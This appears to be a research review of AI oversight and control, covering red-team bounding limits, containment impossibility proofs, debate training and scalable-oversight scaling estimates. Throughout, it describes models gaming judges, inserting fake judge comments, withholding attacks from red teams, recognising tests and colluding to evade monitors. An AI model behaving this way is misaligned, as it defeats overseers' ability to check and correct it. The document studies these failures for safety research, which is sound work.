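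Anthropic has this problem too. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section titled "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot." The effect in Anthropic's models may not have been as large as in Google's small run, but the company has to account for it whenever it uses their reasoning as evidence of safety.

Cheng also points to a model that may have passed a level before anyone could test for it. The CoTControl benchmark measures how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than all the models current in October 2026, but the benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that the model may already have had part of the ability that defines ACL-2 while Google had no measurement of it. The comparison does not show that the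 model ever disguised its reasoning to hide a bad intention, which is harder to observe than controlling written reasoning on request.

### Whether oversight will get harder

*Loss of Oversight*, a May report from UK AISI, examines the broader question of how long current methods of oversight will last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, a literature review, and their own analysis. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet ready to compensate.

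UK AISI says existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems, partly because of features that developers could lose, such as reasoning in readable text and models' limited ability to game tests. The researchers identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some have already begun, since frontier models are increasingly able to recognize tests and adjust their behavior. Several could happen together, and because developers do not routinely track many of these features, they might lose some oversight without noticing.

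The chain of thought is currently the most informative signal, according to Taylor's summary. Monitoring only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, but works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Future systems might store memories in a form people cannot read, or keep updating their weights between uses. A developer could not be sure that a level assigned to such a system still applied months later.

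The experts disagreed about how much reassurance to take from a model's good behavior in controlled scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. They also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest about its reasoning would remain honest in real use, and whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm without stronger evidence of alignment. A company's view on these questions can decide whether it considers a model safe to deploy, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

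Taylor's personal view is that present oversight is "Not great, not terrible." People can usually catch models that deliberately do something bad, but Taylor thinks researchers may currently be "playing on easy-mode." The report's estimates of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so UK AISI's researchers expect oversight to start eroding while models are still well short of superintelligence.

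## Why the safety argument breaks down at superintelligence

A developer whose oversight is weakening can still respond with better monitors, tighter access controls and harder tests. Korbak and colleagues' roadmap stops at superintelligence because no test using present methods could show that the safeguards around a superintelligent model were good enough.

In his talk, Korbak bases his example safety case on the claim that the red team's success rate in the evaluation is an upper limit on the risk in real use. To support this claim, the developer has to deploy the same safeguards it tested and scale up its estimate cautiously from a small trial to the full deployment, both of which it can do with a model of any ability. But it also has to show that the red team was at least as effective as a real scheming model would be, and it cannot show this for a superintelligent model.

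### The bounding argument

Korbak's reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. A control safety case needs a red team that attacks the safeguards at least as well as the model could.
2. People can find only some of the possible attacks, so a human red team stops improving at some point while models continue to improve.
3. AI helpers that the developer already has good reason to trust are too weak to make up the difference.
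4. Helpers strong enough to make up the difference might be scheming themselves, and might keep their best attacks secret.
5. People cannot notice that a helper has left out an attack if they could never have found that attack themselves.
6. Therefore nobody can claim with confidence that the red team has bounded what a superintelligent model could do.

The developer of a superintelligent model could not justify an estimate below 100% for the chance that the safeguards would fail if the model attacked. This would be true even if the safeguards happened to be good enough or the model had no harmful goals. Control would therefore contribute nothing to the safety case, which would rest on alignment.

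### Ten gaps in a thousand

Suppose a system can fail in 1,000 ways, and testers find and fix 990 of them. A random fault that is equally likely to trigger any of the 1,000 will cause a failure 1% of the time. An opponent that can find the remaining ten will cause a failure every time.

If the testers then fix nine of the last ten gaps, the random fault becomes ten times less dangerous, but this opponent still succeeds every time. A less capable opponent might find only some of the gaps. The table assumes that such an opponent has the same chance of finding each gap, independently of the others.

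| Gaps left | Random fault hits a gap | Opponent with a 10% chance per gap finds at least one | Opponent with a 50% chance per gap finds at least one | Opponent that finds every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

More testing is well worth the effort for models of roughly human ability or less, because they will mostly find gaps that a good red team has already found. This is why control evaluations make sense for these models. If a model can find every gap, closing some of them doesn't help unless none remain.

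Two teams of testers can compare their lists to estimate how many failures they missed by chance, but not how many every human team would miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of a second catch are already marked. Suppose ten of the 1,000 failures are beyond any human's ability to find, and each team independently finds two-thirds of the other 990. Each list then has 660 failures, and 440 appear on both. The standard estimate of the total is 660 × 660 ÷ 440 = 990, so the testers would search until they had found 990 failures and wrongly conclude that they had found them all.

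### Uneven ability

In the talk, Korbak showed a graph on which the AI's ability overtakes the human red team's. An audience member objected that AI ability is much more uneven than the graph suggests. Well before the AI overtakes the red team, it might come up with some attacks that people would never think of, and the red team might still be finding useful attacks well after that point.

Korbak agreed there might be no sudden change from finding every attack to finding none. But he said the main worry was any attack the red team had missed, so the team should ideally search exhaustively, or at least find the most effective attacks. By that standard, the problem starts earlier when a model's abilities are uneven. A model that is superhuman only at finding software flaws can already find attacks that its testers cannot, even if it is poor at persuading people or planning.

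The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, also thinks weaker AI will combine subhuman and superhuman skills. MIRI's main example in *The Problem* (2024) of how quickly people can fall behind is the board game Go. Within about a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

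Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. An AI can't practice outwitting a company's staff and security systems this way, so it may improve more slowly at that. Even so, counting on a long period in which models are only slightly better than their testers would be unwise.

If a model is better than its red team only at computer security, the developer could keep it away from networks and rely on ordinary control evaluations for everything else. This wouldn't work for a superintelligent model, which would be better than its red team in practically every area.

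### Help from other AI

The best evidence that an AI helper is not scheming is often that it is too weak to scheme well. A developer with no other evidence therefore has to choose between trusted helpers and strong ones.

An audience member from Lakera, an AI security company, suggested a way around this. Lakera had found that its red-teaming models could be much smaller than the models they tested, because they needed to be good at only one thing. Korbak replied that the red team has to both come up with attacks and confirm that they work. Even if a small, trusted model confirmed attacks perfectly, the model that came up with them could still hold some back.

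This also limits how much developers can gain from the fact that checking an idea is often easier than producing it. If a shop owner hires a reformed burglar to test the locks and the burglar demonstrates nine ways in, the owner can easily check each one, but those checks don't show that there are no others.

Korbak thought developers could try to train the helper to reveal more, for instance by rewarding it for every working attack. But he doubted this would fully solve the problem because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying the behavior that training is meant to reinforce. Training can strengthen only what the model does at least occasionally, so developers can't reward an attack that the helper never proposes.

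Developers could also ask several helpers. If three helpers each had a 30% chance of withholding a particular attack, and they decided independently, all three would withhold it only 2.7% of the time. But helpers with similar training may withhold the same attacks, and then three are hardly better than one. Another option is to plant known flaws and see whether the helper reports them. This would expose a lazy or careless helper, but a scheming one could report every flaw that people might plausibly have planted and keep quiet about the rest.

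Lakera's suggestion is more promising if the small model also comes up with the attacks. AlphaGo Zero was far better than any person at Go but could do nothing else, so nobody had to worry that it was scheming. A similarly narrow program might be both strong and safe to trust in an area with clear rules for success, such as finding flaws in software. That would undercut the premise that trusted helpers are too weak. However, a superintelligent model could combine a software flaw with a misleading research result and a persuasive message to an engineer, and a specialist in any one of these might miss the overall plan.

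### Fewer permissions and more time

A developer could avoid relying on the red team by giving the AI very few permissions, but this would make it less useful, as Bostrom recognized. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes that a completely contained machine could not have any information about the real world, and so could not help with any real problem.

Less extreme versions are more useful but also less safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let an AI answer only yes-or-no questions, to limit its opportunity to manipulate people. Twenty such answers can still pick out one option from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). That could help a chemist choose which compound to make, but it would also let the AI steer the choice, and the chemist might not be able to tell a good compound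 from a dangerous one. The arrangement is safest for questions whose answers people can check thoroughly before acting on them.

Imperfect control may also give developers more time. Suppose a misaligned model would find a workable opportunity to cause serious harm about once a week, and safeguards remove 95% of these opportunities. It would then find one about every 20 weeks. If opportunities arise at random, the chance of at least one in the first four weeks falls from 98% to 18%. The added time is valuable if the developer uses it to study the model or make a safer one.

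The bounding argument does not rule any of this out, but it means the developer could not justify the 95%, because safeguards that removed 95% of the opportunities the red team could think of might remove a much smaller share of those the model could think of. This is why Korbak calls safeguards at this level a best effort. A government or company deciding whether to allow such a model would have to accept a risk that nobody could measure.

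### What the impossibility proofs establish

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes two meanings of "impossible." One is that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and the other is "I can't see any way to do that." The bounding argument gives good reasons for the second, weaker claim, since somebody may yet think of a way. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that people cannot control superintelligence.

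The best-known proof, by Alfonseca and colleagues, builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every possible program and input.

Suppose a perfect harm checker could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. Anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T stops, they would write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T. Since Turing showed that no program can determine whether any given program stops, a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

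To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. Containing it in every situation would then require the perfect checker. They acknowledge that people can predict what some programs will do, and that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero.

A few weeks after the paper appeared, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while a developer needs to understand only the one it is building. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also formally verified an operating system. A developer could design an AI that does not run arbitrary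 programs, and CSER sees no reason why an AI would need to run them to surpass people at the tasks people actually face.

This is a convincing answer to the proof, but as CSER acknowledges, it does not make a superintelligence easy to predict. A complex program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

The proof also does not depend on how intelligent a system is. The same reasoning applies to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. The proof therefore cannot support the roadmaps' claim that control should work for today's models but fail for superintelligence.

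Fox, a physicist, raises a narrower objection to the way Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every nontrivial property of what a program computes. Fox argues that containment depends partly on how a machine computes, since it might leak a secret by writing it in memory without including it in its answer. Rice's theorem does not apply to such properties, so it cannot show that containment is undecidable. This objection does not affect the harm checker proof, which uses the halting problem directly.

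### Building a system that people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, and making sure it always stops after a limited number of steps. The developer could then in principle check the AI's answer to every possible input.

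There are too many possible inputs to check them all in advance. A 40-character question takes up 320 bits in a common encoding, so there are 2^320, or about 10^96, possible inputs of that length, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a judge program examine each answer as it is produced and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

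This kind of filter guarantees that every answer meets the judge's standard. The developer still has to write that standard, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. For a superintelligent system, the developer would have to specify in advance what makes an answer harmful, even when no person understands the answer's effects. The guarantee also weakens when the system becomes an agent, which acts repeatedly and may never stop, because a judge that approves each step on its own may miss their combined effect.

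In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees that an algorithm can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though the check may take too long to be practical. He is more concerned about systems that modify themselves, and proves that, under certain assumptions about the modifications, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting certificate of safety.

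The conclusion goes further than the proof, which, as with the harm checker, only excludes a method that works for every system. A developer could still build a particular system that accepts a change to itself only when it comes with a proof that the change is safe. The system would miss many harmless improvements, but it could still make some. Gumbau Mezquita might reply that such a system is no longer fully general, since he thinks restricting self-modification sacrifices generality. But people may well prefer a somewhat less general system that they can check.

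Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because any AI able to check a fully general system would itself be fully general and need its own supervisor. Korbak's similar worry about untrusted helpers would disappear if people knew that a strong helper was honest, but Gumbau Mezquita would still ask for an algorithm that could certify the helper.

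### Hard cases that somebody has to write

A more recent result connects these proofs to the thousand-failure example. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. One rule forbids a certain operation. The gatekeeper can eventually catch any violation by running the program and watching for that operation. But watching can't clear every safe program, because a program that hasn't yet broken the rule might still do so later.

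His example is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture is unproved, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe, even though its code is easy to understand.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sealed environment until time runs out. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in the worst case, where the program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

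Such programs are rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical." This explains why software engineers seldom have to think about the halting problem. The limit could matter more with a superintelligent model, because the model might write hard cases on purpose and submit them for approval.

In that situation, the gatekeeper can still run only the programs it can certify and reject the rest, as long as the certified programs can do the work people need. It would also reject some safe and useful programs. A cleverer opponent could write more programs that the gatekeeper could not judge, but could not get a forbidden one past a sound check.

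That assurance depends on knowing what to forbid. Pérez-Acle treats the forbidden operation as a single recognizable instruction, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume an explicit command that harms people. But harm may come from a long series of ordinary actions, in which case nobody could find the relevant line in the code. The proofs don't address this problem, which may be the harder one for people overseeing a system that understands the consequences of its actions much better than they do.

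### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy argues from several kinds of evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He describes four kinds of control that a passenger could have over a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it predicts that the exercise would be good for them. The passenger gives up safety with the first kind and control with the last, and Yampolskiy argues that the two in between guarantee neither.

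To show that explicit control fails, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but the same is true of people. The control that the roadmaps describe only requires limits on the harm an AI can do, so a self-driving car that ignores the order and stays parked is still safely under control.

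Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. One is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with everything that might disturb the system. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a house on a hot day. People overseeing a superintelligence may have the same problem, because the AI could act in more ways than they could respond to. But people can also reduce what they have to respond to by strictly limiting the AI's permissions. A superintelligence that can only press one of ten buttons needs far less oversight than one with a bank account and an internet connection.

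Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy thinks people could trade some capability for control and get a system that was "very beneficial" with limited risk, which is close to what the roadmaps aim for. But he thinks partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

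If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in 100 years is about 9.5%. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total chance would stay below 0.2% however long people kept using the system. Yampolskiy is right that a constant small risk is unacceptable over a long enough period. To show that control is hopeless, he would also have to show that the risk could not keep falling, for example because AI kept improving faster than the safeguards.

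### What a breakthrough would have to supply

The impossibility proofs do not rule out a controlled superintelligence, but do not help anyone build one. The bounding argument is more useful because it shows where new research would have to succeed. A breakthrough would have to provide a strong helper known to be honest, a way to detect ability that a model is withholding, or a guarantee that does not depend on the red team.

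An honest helper would have to be about as good as the main model at finding attacks, and the developer would need evidence of its honesty that a scheming AI could not fake. That is close to solving alignment for the helper. It might still be easier than aligning the main model, because the helper could work on a narrower task with less access to the outside world. The developer would have much less need for control if it had the same evidence about the main model.

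If the developer had a reliable test for withheld ability, it would not need to know whether the helper was honest. It could use a copy of the model as the red team and run the test to confirm that the copy was trying its hardest. The copy's best attacks would then be a fair measure of the attacks the original could make. But the test would have to work on tasks where no person knows what full effort looks like. Researchers today can usually check their methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know.

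A guarantee that does not depend on the red team would have to cover every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. It might come from a mathematical proof about the system or from direct evidence about its goals. The impossibility results suggest that such a proof should apply to one designed system instead of all possible programs, and should continue to hold when that system changes. It also needs a definition of harm broad enough to include damage people would not recognize until it was too late.

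## Candidate breakthrough: oversight and training that hold beyond human judgement

Developers have to train a model to be a strong and honest helper, and training rewards whatever the judge approves. If the judge can't tell good work from bad, training pushes the model toward work that merely looks good. Researchers are trying to solve this problem through *scalable oversight*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

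Suppose a model can answer questions in two styles. Its plain answers are right 70% of the time, and the judge approves 70% of them. Its confident, polished answers are right only 55% of the time, but the judge approves 80%. Training that rewards the judge's approval will strengthen the polished style. As the model switches to that style, approval will rise by 10 points while accuracy falls by 15, and the developer won't notice the fall without some other way of checking the answers.

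Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at Google DeepMind, as described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces a human one.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

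As training went on, approval kept rising while accuracy started to fall. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or another participant. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### How debate is supposed to work

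In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which the judge also hears from a second strong AI. A simple form has four steps.

1. One AI, Alice, answers a question.
2. Another AI of equal ability, Bob, argues that the answer is wrong, and Alice may reply.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and decides who is right.
4. Training rewards each debater for winning. In Google DeepMind's version, the judge votes eight times, so if six votes go to Alice she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25.

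*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the calculation to show that it doesn't. Bob disputes a single step, which relies on an outside software library, and who is right depends on which version of that library the company has installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

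Honesty is meant to be the winning strategy because a liar has to defend every part of a false story against an equally able opponent who chooses where to attack. Language models were too weak to test this in 2018, so the three researchers used a toy game, described in Quanta Magazine. Two models saw a picture of the number 5, and one had to argue that it was a 6. They took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which decided which was right.

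Debate was originally proposed as a training method, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) stress in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, though people often think of it as a way to get a better answer to one question. After training, people would normally use Alice's answers without any debate, so what matters is whether those answers have become better and more honest. They also warn that the debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge.

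### What the proofs show

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can use a debate to settle questions far too complex for the judge to work out alone. Suppose Alice's answer depends on a calculation of 2^20 steps, about a million. She claims that both halves of the calculation are correct, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they do the same with that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's answer is wrong and Bob always picks a faulty half, the judge will catch the error.

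This assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that Bob can always find the faulty half. The 2018 proof guaranteed the second condition by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Real debaters could run into *obfuscated arguments*, in which both know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take him longer than the age of the universe. He has to guess which range to challenge and will almost certainly guess wrong. Such arguments also arose in earlier experiments, without anyone planning them.

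One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form a person could check. An honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing power. But in the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

*Prover-estimator debate* has Bob estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the mistake. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

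Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob has a 10% chance of picking the false part, so the claim usually goes unrefuted. Under the new rules, Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 points if that part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can expect to gain points only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is.

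Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice using a comparable amount of computation. An honest Alice can also win if she can answer every question her argument raises and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do, because a quarter of those would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. An argument with ten steps that must all be right is less stable, because Bob can cast doubt on the whole argument by doubting each step a little.

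If Alice has no stable argument, the procedure rejects her claim even if it is true. This error is safer than accepting a false claim, but it matters for control because the natural argument that a set of safeguards has no gaps is one in which every part must be right. Alice would have to support that claim another way, such as with overlapping tests that don't all have to be reliable.

The guarantee has other limits. In the proof, Bob's effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. The theorem describes what well-trained debaters would do, but doesn't establish whether actual training would produce such debaters. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of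 stability.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate is brittle, because small errors in the judge's feedback can cause disproportionately large losses in accuracy.

### What happens when models train by debating

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a harder test because the model had to solve the problems itself and was still improving at them.

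The model's accuracy on problems it had not trained on peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with Bob added as a critic. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with debate than with the judge alone. This is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

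Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers put no limit on the length of his critiques, they grew much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this but also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

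Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. He was told to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but she soon learned through training to solve the problems. In both cases, the models learned to follow their incentives over their instructions. That is encouraging when the incentives are right, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test, and a model with hidden goals might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

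Wells and colleagues found similarly mixed results on easier mathematics problems. Debate produced more accurate answers than a weak judge alone, though they reported only one run of each. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when its opponent could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. The answers still improved, apparently because a good answer remained the model's best chance of winning.

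Adding a critic may be enough to protect accuracy, even if the critic itself isn't optimized. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* describes a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which researchers generate many answers and critiques and select those the judge rates highest. On coding problems, selecting answers for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting for better critiques as well made no measurable difference, but the study used only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

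These results suggest that debate can make a model's answers more accurate without making either debater honest. A developer that needs a red team might accept a critic that always attacks, as long as the developer can check the attacks. But debate relies on the debaters really opposing each other, and two copies of a scheming model could both withhold the same attack.

### Whether the judge can use the help

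*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge answers to coding problems and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because approving a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

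In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's points instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at spotting wrong answers, but it would be harder to ensure that the judge could check what the critic says.

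Debate has so far helped people more consistently than models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

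The improvement is real, but a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. The low starting point is partly explained by the study's design, in which about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Even so, the human judges were wrong in more than 40% of cases after hearing both sides, and a developer could not base a safety case on judges like these. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

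Some judges may do better if the two AIs cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus they reach. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. Cooperation is reasonable when the models are honest and merely make mistakes, but not when they might be scheming, because their agreement would then be no evidence that the answer is correct.

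### Passing oversight up a chain

If people can only oversee an AI somewhat stronger than themselves, they could try to reach superintelligence in stages, using each model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely this is to work.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets a rating for each role, based on the Elo system that chess players use:

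Chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating in a game from its general ability, which they measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They assume that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, that its rating then rises linearly with its ability, and that beyond some point more ability makes no difference. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, whatever their general ability. A game may also favor one side, so a Guard can have a higher rating than a Houdini of greater general ability.

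The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the original Guard in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
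| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also extremely low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year.

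An invented example shows when a chain helps. Suppose the AI to be overseen is 800 points above the trusted model, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. In one version of the game, the Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, and in another it has no advantage. Every stage of the chain has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

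| Stages | Ability gap at each stage | Success if the game favors the Guard by 600 points | Success if it favors neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% | 0.03% |

With four stages, each Guard faces a Houdini 200 points above it in ability. The 600-point advantage puts the Guard 400 points ahead in the game, so each Guard wins 91% of the time, and all four win about 68% of the time. With eight stages, each contest is easier for the Guard, but there are more chances to fail. In the game that favors neither side, adding stages only lowers the chance that every Guard wins.

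A chain is therefore most useful where overseeing is easier than evading oversight. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis stayed about the same.

The estimates depend on extending straight lines to models that nobody has tested. The Houdinis were also ordinary models role-playing an escape, which is very different from escaping. More practically, people may not know whether a stage has succeeded. If a scheming model gets past its Guard, it becomes the next Guard, capable but dishonest, and can report that everything is fine.

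### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model may be able to learn what people want even from a supervisor who often gets things wrong. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it as the teacher. They then train a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

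Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that scored 55% would have a result of −25%, because it did worse than its teacher.

The 45% in Google DeepMind's debate results measures what debate added to training with the judge alone. The same formula can instead take as its baseline the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7% when it tried to solve the problems itself. From that baseline, the model recovered 56% of the gap with the judge alone and 76% with debate. A weak supervisor can therefore train a stronger model to perform well above the supervisor's own level, although both figures use the model's peak accuracy, which a developer without an answer key could not identify.

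A student can overtake its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training. It can learn the general pattern and ignore the teacher's mistakes if they are random, but if the teacher makes the same kind of mistake every time, the mistake is part of the pattern. People judging a superintelligent system's work would probably repeat the same kinds of mistakes, since they would tend to miss the same things.

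OpenAI researchers introduced the method in December 2023, five months after the company formed its Superalignment team. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions. GPT-4 then came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was encouraging given the large difference in ability between the two models, but GPT-4 still performed well below its full ability.

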